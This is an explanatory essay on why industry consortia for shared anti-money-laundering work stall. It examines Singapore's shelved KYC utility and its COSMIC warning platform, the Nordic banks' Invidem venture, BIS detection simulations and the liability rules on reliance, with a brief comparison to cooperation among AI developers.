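# Why industry consortia for shared compliance infrastructure often stall: bank KYC and fraud pooling, and cooperation among AI developers

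## What banks try to share, and why sharing looks attractive

Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws in nearly every country require banks to check who their customers are, monitor their payments and alert the authorities when they suspect a crime. These laws aim to stop criminals from disguising where their money came from. The customer checks, called know your customer (KYC), cover who the customer is, who owns it and what risk it carries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, writes the international standards, and more than 200 countries have committed to them.

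Banks mostly do this work alone, even when several of them serve the same customer. Competing banks have set up jointly funded consortia to share some of it. One type is the KYC utility, a shared company or platform that collects and verifies customer information once for several banks. Other consortia pool warnings about fraudsters or search their members' payment records together. Many of these schemes have closed or shrunk, although the case for them looks strong in theory.

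### One company, four banks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies to banks from July 2027, sets out the duties in detail. Suppose a furniture importer opens accounts at four banks, one for everyday payments, one for a loan, one for foreign currency and one because its largest supplier banks there. Before the importer can use an account, the bank must collect the company's legal name and form, registered address, registration and tax numbers, and the names of the people who may act for it. The bank must also find the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company, perhaps through two holding companies and a trust. It must check these owners against documents or other reliable sources and against the official ownership register. If the register does not match the bank's findings, the bank normally has 14 days to report the mismatch.

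The bank then rates the importer's risk. It asks what the account is for, how much money will move through it, and where that money comes from and goes. It also checks sanctions lists and finds out whether any owner is a politically exposed person, meaning someone in prominent public office or a relative or close associate of one. A higher rating requires extra steps, such as tracing the owners' wealth or getting a senior manager's approval. If the bank cannot complete the basic checks, it must turn the importer away and consider reporting it.

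A bank must also refresh the file at least once a year for a higher-risk customer, at least every five years for any other, and sooner if something relevant changes. When the importer takes on a new shareholder, four banks each have to find out and update their own files.

Each bank also monitors transactions by searching payment records for patterns that suggest crime and comparing the payments with what the importer said about its business. Software usually raises the alerts, and staff investigate them. If the bank still suspects money laundering, it must send a suspicious transaction report (a suspicious activity report in the US and the UK) to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses such reports. The bank must hold the payment until it has reported, and may then go ahead if the unit gives no contrary instruction within three working days. It may not tell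 the importer, and it may not tell other banks, with some exceptions such as banks in the same group or banks that handle the same transaction. So one of the four banks can report the importer while the other three carry on as before.

### Saving work and seeing more

In *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project*, a set of questions and answers about a utility it had shelved, the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) explained why it had wanted one. It said that banks duplicate each other's work, that customers provide the same information several times, and that criminals exploit the fact that one bank knows things another does not. The first two are the same problem, experienced by banks and by customers. The third is a separate problem, and a scheme can solve either one without addressing the other.

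In a survey reported by the trade publication A-Team Insight, more than half of the firms spent between $1,500 and $3,000 on a single client review. At those prices, one round of reviews at the importer's four banks costs about $6,000 to $12,000, and three quarters of that is for duplicated work. If all four banks rate the importer as higher risk and review it every year, the five-year total is about $30,000 to $60,000. The survey figures are the firms' own estimates, and a utility could not save all of the duplicated cost because it would charge fees and each bank would still have to rate the risk itself.

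Customers dislike the repetition too. Encompass (2025), which sells KYC software and so has an interest in the answer, surveyed 250 corporate treasurers and found that 92% had received requests for the same information more than once. Swift, the bank-owned payment-messaging network, sells a KYC registry, and its *The need for a common standard* attributes the repetition to banks asking for different documents, so that clients send the same facts in different formats. Banks that want to share one file must first agree on what goes into it. Standard Chartered's *How to make onboarding new Customers simpler, faster and better* (2019) puts a common standard, accepted by both banks and regulators, first among a utility's requirements.

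The other gain is a wider view. FATF's *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022) compares a single bank's view to one small piece of a large puzzle. Criminals exploit this limited view through layering, which means passing money through a series of transactions, often at several banks, to distance it from the crime. Suppose the importer is a front for a fraud gang. On Monday €300,000 from the gang's victims arrives at bank A, labelled as payment for furniture. On Tuesday the importer moves it to its own account at bank B, on Wednesday to bank C, and on Thursday to bank D, which sends it to a supplier abroad. Bank B sees a company moving money between its own accounts, as companies do every day. Bank D sees an importer paying a supplier, as the importer said it would. Someone with all four banks' records would see the whole sum cross four banks in four days and leave the country.

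Pooling can also clear people of suspicion because, as FATF noted, information from another bank may show that a payment that looked odd was harmless. False alarms are a large part of the cost of monitoring, and BIS's *Project Hertha* cites reports that as many as 95% of the alerts in many banks' systems are false.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has tried to measure how much more money laundering banks would catch together. It used artificial data because no real data set covers many banks and also marks the criminal accounts. In its first attempt, described in BIS (2023), researchers generated domestic and cross-border payments, planted laundering patterns in them, and compared detection by single institutions with detection at national and cross-border level. According to BIS's *Project Aurora*, joint analysis detected up to three times as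 much complex laundering as today's approach, with up to 80% fewer false positives. But in that comparison, today's approach meant separate banks applying fixed rules, while the joint analysis used machine learning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better software, which a bank could buy by itself.

Project Hertha, which BIS ran with the Bank of England, separates the two better. The team simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions over a year and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. It gave the banks and the payment system's operator the same kind of machine-learning model and let each flag the same share of accounts. Banks working alone found 44% of the criminal accounts. The operator, which sees payments between all the banks but little about their customers, found 39%. When banks fed the operator's risk scores into their own models, they found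 49%. For laundering patterns absent from the training data, the scores raised the banks' detection rate from 33% to 41%. BIS called the overall improvement material but small.

That is far less than three times as much, though results varied widely around the average. The network view doubled detection accuracy for some schemes that ran through many accounts at several banks, but it helped much less with schemes that used few accounts and mixed bank transfers with cash. Full pooling might also do better than Hertha's design, in which banks received risk scores and never saw one another's records. The wider view seems to help most against the organised schemes that a single bank is least likely to spot, and to add little elsewhere.

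Promoters of shared compliance infrastructure tend to promise both gains at once. *A KYC–AML utility*, a McKinsey pitch, says a single shared body would greatly reduce its members' costs and greatly improve the detection of laundering. But the two gains come mostly from different customers. Standard Chartered expected the most obvious savings at the start of account opening, for simple, low-risk clients. Better detection comes from sharing information about the few customers who have something to hide.

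### Files, warnings and transactions

Customer files are the least sensitive thing that banks can pool. Much of the importer's file is already in public registers, and the importer supplied the rest and would probably be glad to do so only once. But the file also contains personal data about the owners, including their dates of birth, home addresses and copies of their passports. A leak from a store that serves every large bank in a country would be worse than a leak from one bank.

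A warning contains far less information but can do far more harm. If the single line "This company's director used forged invoices" is wrong, or concerns someone with the same name, the director may lose every account at once. Regulators use the term de-risking for banks closing or refusing accounts to avoid risk, including those of innocent customers, and FATF advised firms that share information to take steps against it. The secrecy of suspicious transaction reports also makes warnings harder to share.

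Technology can solve part of the problem. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) describes a Mexican platform on which banks exchange hashes, strings of characters computed from a customer's details, along with agreed codes for the type of suspicion. Two banks with the same customer get a match without either disclosing a name. This protects the data in transit, but it doesn't help a customer whom the first bank flagged by mistake, because the second bank still learns of the flag.

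Raw transactions are the most intrusive to pool, because they cover everyone. A company's payments reveal its suppliers, its prices and the months when it runs short of cash. A person's payments can reveal a doctor, a trade union or a church. Almost all of these records concern people who have done nothing wrong. In Hertha's simulation, which the team tried to make realistic, only 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were criminal. Banks also worry that a rival with access to the records could pick out the customers most worth poaching.

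European Union rules let banks in an approved partnership exchange all three kinds of data, but only about customers who present a higher risk or about whom the banks need more information to judge the risk. A bank may not turn a customer away based on another bank's information without making its own assessment. To exchange information on suspicious transactions, it needs the agreement of the financial intelligence unit that received the report. These limits suit the work of finding criminals, but they exclude ordinary, low-risk importers, whose files account for much of the duplicated work. Banks that want to save that work need another legal basis.

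### What counts as a stall

A consortium has stalled if its founders shelve it before it opens, wind it down later, or run it well short of the scope they announced. For example, six banks might promise a utility for all their corporate customers by 2022. If it opens in 2024 with all six banks and all those customers, it is late but has not stalled. If it opens on time with two banks and a few hundred small firms, and has not grown five years later, it has stalled. Founders may call this a pause or a first phase, so the fair test is to compare what they said at the launch with who uses the scheme some years later. A project that its founders announced as a small experiment, and that stays small, has not stalled.

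In January 2019, Standard Chartered wrote that KYC utilities had yet to take off outside a few specialist examples, such as Swift's registry, where more than 3,000 banks were using one another's files. John Cusack, the bank's former global head of financial crime compliance, added that people knew what building a utility would take and that the conditions for it were missing. There are four competing explanations of which conditions were missing.

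A shared system costs money long before it saves any, and its members must keep their own systems running in the meantime. Standard Chartered saw the greatest difficulty where banks had already paid for their own new digital platforms. If these costs are the main obstacle, narrow, cheap schemes should survive more often than ambitious ones.

Under European Union rules, each member of a partnership remains responsible for its own compliance, so a bank answers to its supervisor even when the mistake began elsewhere. A careful bank therefore repeats the check, and the saving disappears. If liability determines whether these schemes succeed, they should do best where the law lets one bank use another's check in place of its own.

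Banks need a legal basis for passing on personal data, and may be unsure whether they have one. About 41% of the countries that answered a FATF survey said that their legal gateways, the provisions that permit sharing, influence how much detail authorities and firms share. FATF also found firms hesitating to share even where a gateway existed. If legal uncertainty is what holds banks back, sharing should increase sharply once parliament passes a clear statute.

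A bank that files a warning in a shared pool pays for the staff time and risks a complaint from the customer, while its rivals get the protection. Each bank would therefore rather read the pool than add to it, which economists call free riding. Detection can fall sharply when banks don't contribute. In Hertha, the payment operator's models found 39% of criminal accounts when trained on confirmed past cases and 6% without them. Those confirmations come mostly from banks, which know how their investigations ended.

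Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar choice. They compete for the same customers, and each tests its own models for much the same dangers, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computers. Each sees only the misuse on its own systems, so a person banned by one developer can open an account with the next. They have begun to exchange safety information, share evaluations of their models and report to incident databases. The law requires banks to make their checks, whereas AI developers do much of their safety work by choice, which could make cooperation easier both to start and to abandon. Whether their cooperation also stalls may depend on which of the four obstacles stalled the banks' efforts.

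## Singapore's two attempts: a KYC utility shelved in 2018 and a warning platform launched in 2024

Singapore's banks have tried to share both customer files and warnings. In 2017 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, was working with banks on a KYC utility for corporate customers. MAS and the banks shelved it in November 2018, before it opened. In April 2024 MAS launched COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can tell one another about suspicious companies, and in 2026 it said that COSMIC would expand to cover more banks and more kinds of crime. Both schemes had the same city and regulator, so the reasons for their different outcomes should lie in the schemes or in what changed in the years between them.

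### One utility for every kind of company

By then, Singapore had dealt with most of the repeated checking of individuals. MyInfo, a government service, lets people authorise a bank to fetch verified personal data from government agencies. MAS and the government's technology agency began a trial with four banks in 2017. A year later, more than 20 financial institutions were using MyInfo for over 110 services, according to *Singapore FinTech*, a 2018 speech by Ravi Menon, then MAS's managing director. Menon thought this had substantially solved the problem for individuals, but said companies were far more complex.

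A bank's file on a company contains information that no government agency holds, such as why the company wants the account and how much money it expects to move. The information that agencies do hold may also be less reliable. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) found that information on who owned Singapore's companies was available, but that hardly anyone verified it apart from the banks and other firms that check their own customers. MyInfo could give a bank information about a person that needed no further checking, but somebody still had to check companies, and the utility would have done this once for all its members.

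Menon described those members as local and foreign banks. The companies' registry, the financial regulators and the people who run the government's data systems worked with the banks to determine which state records could meet which of the banks' requirements, and how to deliver the records securely. ABS counted this cooperation as the project's biggest achievement. The ambitious design called for a single system to handle the whole process for every type of corporate client, from small local trading firms to multinationals with dozens of subsidiaries.

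The banks' needs also differed. For example, one bank might identify every owner with at least 25% of a company, while a more cautious bank identifies those with at least 10%. If the utility uses the 25% threshold, the cautious bank must ask the customer about the remaining owners itself and loses much of its saving. If the utility uses 10%, the other bank pays for checks it doesn't want, and its customers answer more questions than before. The banks have to settle each such difference or pay for software that can do both. Menon said they had made good progress on harmonising their processes and connecting the utility to their systems, which he called difficult given how much those systems varied.

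The proposed system would have cost the banks more than it saved them, so MAS paused it. "We tried, we failed, we will learn," Menon said, adding that the problem still needed solving. ABS's main lesson was that it is difficult and expensive to bring different banks together while looking for one solution for all clients.

McKinsey noted that, besides the cost of setting up the utility, the banks had to invest significant sums in moving their old customer records into it and connecting their own systems to it. The cost of a shared office or database falls for each member as more join, but each new bank must still pay to move its own records and connect its own systems.

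### The break-even condition

Menon's verdict comes down to a short piece of arithmetic. Let S be the amount that all the member banks together save in a year. Let R be the yearly cost of the shared company, including repayment of what it cost to build. Let I be the amount that the banks together spend, once, on integration and on moving old records, and T the number of years over which they spread that spending. The utility pays for itself if

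S > R + I / T

Each bank faces its own version of the test. If a bank saves s a year, pays the utility a yearly fee f, and spends i on its own integration, it gains only if

s > f + i / T

If the fees cover R and every bank passes its own test, the group also passes. The group can pass even when one bank fails, because the group can gain overall while that bank loses.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Four banks, W, X, Y and Z, plan a utility that will cost 10 million dollars a year, and they agree to split that equally. W and X would each spend 10 million on integration. Y and Z have simpler systems and would spend 5 million each. All four spread the integration cost over five years. In millions of dollars a year, their positions are:

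| Bank | Saving | Fee | Integration | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 8 | 2.5 | 2 | +3.5 |
| X | 6 | 2.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| Y | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Z | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| All four | 20 | 10 | 6 | +4 |

The group would gain 4 million a year, but Z would lose 1.5 million, so Z leaves. The other three must then split the 10 million, which raises their fee to about 3.3 million each. Y, which was slightly ahead, is now slightly behind, so it leaves too. W and X would then pay 5 million each, which puts X a million behind. If X leaves, W would have to pay the full 10 million alone. A project worth 4 million a year to its members collapses because one small member would lose money on it. The example slightly understates the problem because it assumes that the remaining banks save as much as before. In practice, a shared file saves less when fewer banks share it.

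Once the banks have paid for integration, they can't get the money back, so it no longer affects whether they stay. Z would still leave because its fee exceeds its saving, but Y would stay because its saving of 4 million exceeds its fee of 3.3 million. W and X would stay too. A utility is therefore most fragile at the planning stage, which is when Singapore shelved its own.

The banks could also make the plan work by paying unequal fees. If W and X each paid a million more and Z paid only half a million, all four would gain. But W and X would have to disclose how much they expected to save, and each would do better by understating it.

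In Singapore, the costs seem to have exceeded the savings for the banks as a whole, not just for one member. Menon compared the cost with the banks' combined savings, and IBS Intelligence, a banking-technology publication, quoted a passage of the after-action report about the overall margins "at a systemic level". In the example, this would be like integration costing 60 million dollars in total instead of 30 million. The yearly cost would rise to 22 million against savings of 20 million, leaving no gain to divide however the fees were split.

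ABS advised starting smaller, dividing up the market, designing the utility differently or finding better technology. Starting smaller works only if the costs fall faster than the savings. Leaving out the most complicated clients might achieve this, because they account for much of the design work and the easiest savings come from simple clients. Standard Chartered (2018) instead suggested that small, specialised utilities might make more sense for customers who need accounts at several banks and carry a particular kind of heightened risk. Reviewing such a customer takes a lot of work, so sharing even a few reviews could save a good deal, provided the banks agree on a common standard.

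COSMIC, which Standard Chartered later helped build, also concentrates on risky customers, but it has no shared file. Each bank still collects and checks its own documents, and COSMIC carries only the information one bank needs to share with another about a customer it has begun to suspect.

### How a warning passes through COSMIC

COSMIC stands for Collaborative Sharing of Money Laundering/Terrorism Financing Information and Cases. MAS developed the platform with three local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, and three foreign ones, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered.

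The platform needed a change in the law because criminals are unlikely to consent to their banks sharing suspicions about them, though an ordinary business may agree to let its banks share its registration documents. MAS consulted the public in October 2021, and in May 2023 Parliament amended the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 to permit the sharing and set conditions for it. The amendments took effect on 1 April 2024, the day COSMIC opened. MAS had hoped to open it in the first half of 2023, A-Team Insight reported.

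In its initial phase, COSMIC covers three risks in banking for businesses (MAS, 2024). The first is the misuse of legal persons, which means using companies, often with no real business, to hide who owns money. The second is the misuse of trade finance, such as borrowing or moving money against goods that don't exist or are falsely priced. The third is proliferation financing, which means raising or moving money for weapons of mass destruction.

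A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows certain objectively defined red flags. MAS's rules set out three kinds of sharing, with stricter conditions when the consequences for the customer are more serious.

Suppose the importer from the previous section, a front for a fraud gang, has accounts at four of the six banks. Bank A notices that the importer is paying far more than market price for its furniture and that its director avoids questions about the price. If these red flags reach the threshold for a request, bank A may ask bank B, which receives some of the money, what it knows. Bank B can answer that the money leaves again within a day. Bank A can then tell whether it is dealing with a careless business or a laundering scheme.

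If the red flags pass a higher threshold, bank A can send what it knows to the other banks that deal with the importer without being asked. Those banks may have noticed nothing, because each sees only ordinary payments. Bank A puts the importer on a watchlist, which all participating banks can consult, only after the higher threshold has been passed and the bank has also reported the importer to the authorities and decided to end the relationship. The conditions are stricter because a listing reaches every participant and can do the most harm.

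These steps also reduce free riding a little. A bank that sends a request reveals that it is worried about the customer, so it has to give some information to get any. The watchlist requires no such exchange. Because sharing is voluntary in the initial phase, a bank could legally check every new customer against the list and never add a name. MAS runs the platform and also supervises the six banks, so it can notice which of them contribute and could press the others to do so. It has not said whether it uses that knowledge.

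### The risk of closing too many accounts

De-risking is a particular danger in a scheme like this because a bank faces a heavier penalty for keeping a criminal customer than for dropping an innocent one. If a bank keeps a customer despite another bank's warning, and the customer turns out to be a criminal, the supervisor will ask why it ignored the warning. Closing an innocent firm's account only loses the bank its fees. A bank that considers only its own interests will therefore close some accounts that are probably harmless. An innocent firm may lose its other large banks too, since all of them can read the same warning.

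COSMIC's main protection for customers is the red-flag condition, which keeps most of them off the platform. The Act also requires banks to have policies and safeguards that keep the information confidential. MAS encouraged customers to reply promptly when a bank asks about their business, so that the bank has the facts it needs to judge the risk. A prompt answer can clear up a misunderstanding, but only if the bank asks. Mistaken listings are a familiar problem in older fraud databases, which are tolerable largely because of how they handle complaints.

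Lawrence Wong (2024), then finance minister and chairman of MAS, told Parliament that the platform began with only six banks partly because they needed to build confidence in one another's handling of confidential information. He was answering a member who wanted a similar platform for law firms, accountants and companies that set up other companies. Wong said the government might study this once the banks' platform worked well.

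In August 2023, before COSMIC launched, police arrested ten foreigners linked to organised crime, including scams and online gambling, and seized about S$3 billion in assets. They investigated more than 20 companies connected to the ten, and MAS later fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, according to Sun (2026), in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. At least three of those nine institutions must have been outside COSMIC's group of six. Lawyers, estate agents and a corporate services firm also came under scrutiny. Even perfect sharing of warnings among the six banks would therefore have revealed only part of the group's activity.

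Parliament had passed the amendments three months before the arrests, so the case did not prompt COSMIC, but it made the argument for such a platform much easier to follow.

### What COSMIC has achieved

In its first year, COSMIC led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious customer accounts and detect two suspicious networks, Sun reported. That is about 190 accounts per bank, enough to show that the banks use the voluntary platform, but not how well they use it. Nobody has published how many of those customers turned out to be criminals, how many were innocent, or how many the banks would have dropped anyway. A platform that encouraged excessive de-risking would also lead to many closures.

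The two networks may be better evidence, because networks are the hardest thing for a single bank to see. Two is a small number for a year's work by six major banks, though one network could involve dozens of companies and a lot of money.

Later claims are vaguer. In August 2026 MAS said that COSMIC had led banks to file additional suspicious transaction reports and close a significant number of accounts. It also said the shared information had exposed suspicious networks and helped the authorities' investigations. Fintech News Singapore reported these claims without figures, and Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) called the early results encouraging on the basis of the same claims. It would be especially useful to know how many additional reports banks filed and how many of them led to an investigation.

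FATF's evaluators, who finished their visit in July 2025, were favourable on the whole. They recommended that Singapore expand COSMIC and praised the country's legal changes and new ways of sharing data as the clearest sign of its willingness to try new measures. Their criticism of the wider system also applies to COSMIC. They found that Singapore's agencies cooperate very well but do not clearly document their progress or track it with performance indicators, and that the system needs to be better at producing demonstrable results.

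The government accepted the recommendation on 6 May 2026, the day FATF published its report. In *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026), published by the Ministry of Home Affairs, MAS and two ministries announced that COSMIC would admit other major banks and allow sharing in "significant cases". In August MAS added that the expansion would go beyond the three original risks and take up to two years. It said it would weigh wider sharing against undue de-risking and the need to protect customers' information.

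COSMIC has moved slowly but has not stalled. MAS originally planned to extend the platform in stages to more institutions and risks, and later to make some of the sharing compulsory. More than two years after opening, COSMIC still had the same six banks and three risks, and the expansion may not be complete until 2028. Fintech News Singapore's account of the August plan contains nothing about compulsory sharing. If sharing stays voluntary as membership grows, free riding may become more of a problem, because a bank that doesn't share information is easier to overlook among twenty members than among six.

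### Pooling payments to find scams

COSMIC also leaves out the crime that affects Singapore's residents most. FATF named fraud, especially scams and other online fraud, as the country's most prominent money-laundering threat. Singapore had opened more than 11,000 money-laundering investigations in five years, most of them into low-level money mules, people who let criminals pass stolen money through their accounts. Mules are often individuals with ordinary bank accounts, but COSMIC covers businesses.

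MAS is testing a different method, in which five banks pool past transaction data, including account numbers, to see whether AI models trained on it detect scams better. MAS calls the trial a proof of value, meaning a test of whether the idea is worth developing. In its description of the trial, republished by Mondo Visione in May 2026, MAS said that the data would be deleted at the end and listed hashing among the safeguards. Hashing lets a model follow money from one bank to the next without seeing any account numbers. But unless the banks also mix in a secret key, it gives only limited protection, because account numbers are short enough for a computer to try every possible one.

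Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, told the Singapore FinTech Festival in November 2026 that a victim's money can pass through several institutions within minutes, which is the same reasoning as in BIS's simulations of joint detection. Chiang (2026), in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*, reported that MAS would begin a design study in early 2027 of how a permanent system should operate and who should govern it.

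The trial can show whether five banks' data contain patterns that one bank's data do not, but not whether the banks would act in time. When money is gone within minutes, patterns found in last year's records help only if a permanent system can check live payments and the banks have agreed who may stop a payment.

A permanent system would also face a legal question that COSMIC avoids. The 2023 amendments let a bank share information about a customer who has shown red flags, but pooled payments include every customer's. MAS would probably need Parliament to provide another legal basis, and it could expect data-protection objections like those a Dutch payment-pooling scheme met. The trial is easier to defend because its data is deleted at the end, but a permanent system could not rely on that.

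### Which change made the difference

COSMIC differed from the utility in at least three ways. It carried much less data, it had a statute behind it, and the regulator owned it. Because all three changed at once, simply comparing the schemes can't separate their effects, but some of the evidence bears more on one change than on the others.

The strongest explanation for COSMIC's launch is that it required less data, because this directly addresses the reason Menon gave for the KYC utility's failure. COSMIC's banks did not have to agree on a common customer file, move their old records, or rebuild the way they open accounts. Integration costs must have been far lower, though MAS gave no cost figures at launch, so outsiders cannot calculate the difference. MyInfo's growth supports this explanation, since it also supplies a limited set of standard facts and expanded from four banks to more than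 20 institutions in about a year.

A bank also needs less trust to use a warning than to use a utility's file. If the file replaces the bank's own check, the bank has to trust that the utility did the work properly, since the bank still answers to its supervisor for mistakes. A COSMIC warning adds to the bank's own check. The bank can investigate further, and it is no worse off if the warning proves wrong, as long as it doesn't close the account without investigating.

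The statute was necessary for COSMIC, but its absence probably doesn't explain why the utility failed. Menon, ABS and McKinsey all attributed the failure to cost and design. A company that wants an account can usually agree to share its own documents, so the utility could have done much of its work with customers' consent, an option COSMIC didn't have. Laws in the US and the UK also protect banks that share suspicions, and how much banks use them is a better test of what a statute achieves by itself.

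The effect of MAS's ownership is harder to judge. MAS was also closely involved in the utility, which Menon called "our proposed solution", so the regulator's support was evidently not enough. Owning the platform is a stronger commitment. A regulator that pays some of the shared cost reduces R for the banks, and one that runs the system can reassure them that it approves of how they use it. Six banks would have found it much harder to set up a common watchlist of suspects on their own, even with a law that allowed it, because each would have worried about how MAS would judge its decisions.

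The two schemes also had different purposes, which makes the comparison less fair to the utility. The banks judged the utility by whether it would save them money, and concluded that it would not. Nobody has required COSMIC to pay for itself. It exists to catch criminals, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the banks, including the victims of crime. The utility might have gone ahead at a loss if MAS had judged it by how many criminals it might catch, and the six banks might well have shelved COSMIC if they had needed to justify it by their own savings.

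The next two years should help distinguish between some of these explanations. As COSMIC expands to more members and more types of crime, the regulator will still own it and the statute will still govern it. If the expansion slows down or costs much more than expected, that would support the view that COSMIC worked because its scope was small. The scam project is a harder test because it involves far more data than COSMIC, and MAS has yet to decide how it should be run.

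## The Nordic banks' joint KYC company, and the wider record of KYC utilities

In July 2019, eight months after Singapore shelved its KYC utility, six Nordic banks (Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank) announced a joint KYC company, later named Invidem. The European Commission had already cleared it. Unlike Singapore's utility, Invidem opened and sold its service, but by the end of 2023 Swedbank valued its stake at zero.

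Money-laundering cases gave the banks an obvious motive to work together. In 2018 the public learned that Danske Bank's branch in Estonia had laundered criminal money for Russian oligarchs, and Nordea, SEB and Swedbank also faced laundering allegations. An earlier plan by five banks followed regulators' criticism of some of them for weak controls, according to PYMNTS's *Nordic Banks Collaborate To Improve AML, KYC*. The law firm Willkie, in *Nordic banks collaborate to offer KYC services* (2019), described the joint company as largely a response to the laundering cases.

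Yet Invidem would have done little to help banks notice Russian money passing through Tallinn, as in the Estonian case. According to Swedbank's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019), it would start with large and medium-sized companies based in the Nordic region. The scandals probably explain why the banks were willing to spend money together on compliance better than why they chose this project.

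The project did address a side effect of the scandals, as banks had begun asking their business customers more and harder questions. Marit Bø Bornstein, who became Invidem's chief executive in March 2020, said companies asked her almost weekly when the service would open because they were so tired of repeating their answers. Her interview with S&P Global appears in *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage*, published by BIIA, a trade association for business-information firms. The article also cites a survey in which some companies had as many as three full-time employees supplying documents to banks.

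### One file with 200 facts

Invidem collected information from company registers, stock exchanges and the companies themselves. It verified the information, packaged it and sold it to banks. A company would supply its details once and confirm them from time to time.

The founders had already agreed on what goes into a KYC file, a question that gave Singapore's banks so much trouble. Their common standard, which they did not publish, had more than 200 data points, and Bornstein considered it Invidem's main advantage over other utilities. The founders called their collaboration "effective and successful", and Fredrik Millde, the interim chief executive, told WealthBriefingAsia that this referred to the first draft of the standard. He also expected staff to do part of the validation by hand, which adds cost with every new file, whereas software costs much the same for a thousand files as for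 ten thousand.

Invidem supplied facts and left all judgement to the banks. Bornstein said that data-protection and competition law limited what Invidem could handle, so it made no risk assessments and passed none on. She also worried that a company wrongly labelled a criminal through faulty analysis would never get a bank account again. Invidem avoided that danger by leaving out suspicions, whereas COSMIC has to manage it.

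The founders first announced a 2020 launch, and Bornstein later aimed for the first half of 2021. Invidem opened in September 2021, according to Vixio's *KYC Utilities* (2022). It had signed long-term contracts with two software suppliers, Encompass and iMeta, to build the platform, according to Finextra's *Nordic KYC utility selects technology partners*. Bornstein admitted in RegTech Analyst's *Invidem launches KYC services in the Nordics* that the road to launch "has not been easy". She told The Paypers, a payments publication, that some dependencies in such projects become apparent only very late, and that countries interpret the rules differently.

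In March 2022 Millde told Vixio that the system was working well, though the company declined to comment. The following month Invidem signed its first client from outside the six owners (Constantinovici, 2022, *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*). The founders had hoped for much more, expecting to sell to other Nordic banks, and Bornstein had talked of later adding insurers, law firms and data on private-banking customers.

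### What became of Invidem

The clearest evidence is in the accounts of one owner, Swedbank. Its *Annual and Sustainability Report 2023* lists a one-sixth stake in Invidem that had cost 122 million Swedish kronor and was now worth nothing. Swedbank put in 49 million kronor in 2022 but only 3 million in 2023. Its share of the company's 2023 loss was 29 million, which wiped out the remaining value of the stake. The founders had agreed to invest equally, so if the others put in as much as Swedbank, the six banks together spent about 730 million kronor, or roughly $70 million.

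Swedbank gave no reason for the loss, did not mention a closure, and still counted Invidem among its joint ventures at the end of the year. None of the six owners appears to have explained publicly what went wrong.

Measured against what its founders announced, Invidem stalled, and the fall in funding is better evidence of this than the book value of zero. A joint venture's book value can reach zero while the business carries on, because the owner subtracts its share of each year's losses from what it paid in. But 3 million kronor from each of six owners makes 18 million, and Invidem had employed about 40 people, whose salaries alone would probably have cost at least twice that. Either clients were covering most of the costs, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of that size, or the owners had largely stopped supporting the company.

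Invidem's owners could easily have afforded to keep funding it. Swedbank's 49 million kronor in 2022 was about 2% of its IT spending that year, and in 2023 the bank made a profit of 34 billion kronor. The owners presumably stopped because they were getting too little for their money, though the accounts don't show whether the service was too expensive, too little used, or both.

### Who may rely on whom

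One reason a bank might get too little from a shared file is that it is legally responsible for the file's mistakes. Using another firm's check in place of one's own is called reliance. FATF's Recommendation 17 lets countries permit reliance for identifying the customer, identifying its beneficial owners, and understanding the purpose of the account, but not for monitoring the customer afterwards.

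A bank that relies on another firm's customer check must get the information immediately and make sure it can obtain copies of the documents without delay when it asks. The other firm must be supervised and subject to rules on customer checks and record-keeping. Countries should also consider the risk in the place where that firm is based. Even when the bank meets every condition, it remains ultimately responsible for the check.

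Directive (EU) 2015/849, which was in force throughout the Nordic project, followed the same pattern. It allowed member states to let banks rely on other firms covered by the AML rules, on those firms' member organisations or federations, and on comparable supervised institutions elsewhere. The EU's 2024 regulation allows banks to rely only on firms that must themselves apply AML rules. Under both, a bank that relies on another organisation keeps final responsibility.

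A typical utility doesn't fit Recommendation 17, which is designed for a firm that has its own relationship with the customer, such as an insurer that introduces a client to a bank. Invidem had no such relationship. It described its clients as the firms subject to AML rules and itself as their supplier of information. A bank that hands part of its checks to such a supplier is outsourcing, which Recommendation 17 and the directive both treat separately. The contractor acts on the bank's behalf, and the bank is responsible for its errors. The 2024 regulation also bars banks from outsourcing certain decisions, including the customer's risk rating and whether to accept the customer.

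Lawmakers have good reasons for this strictness. The bank holds the account and sees the money move, and the supervisor can fine it or take away its licence. If responsibility passed to whoever did the check, each bank would have an incentive to choose the checker that asked the fewest questions, and criminals would soon learn which checker that was. A shared utility increases this danger, because one mistake reaches every member and nobody would have a reason to check again.

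### How a shared check gets repeated

This time, the furniture importer with accounts at four banks is an honest business. In this example, which uses invented figures, a full review takes each bank ten hours: four to collect the documents, three to verify them, and three to rate the risk and decide. Working alone, the banks spend 40 hours in total. If a utility collects and verifies the documents once, each bank spends an hour loading the file into its own system.

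| Hours spent on the importer | Banks work alone | Shared file, banks trust it | Shared file, banks recheck it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Verifying them | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Loading the file | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Rating risk and deciding | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | 35 |

The banks save 17 hours if they trust the file, but only five if each one verifies it again. Out of those five hours' savings they must still pay for the utility's software, managers and sales staff, which leaves almost nothing even if the utility does its job perfectly.

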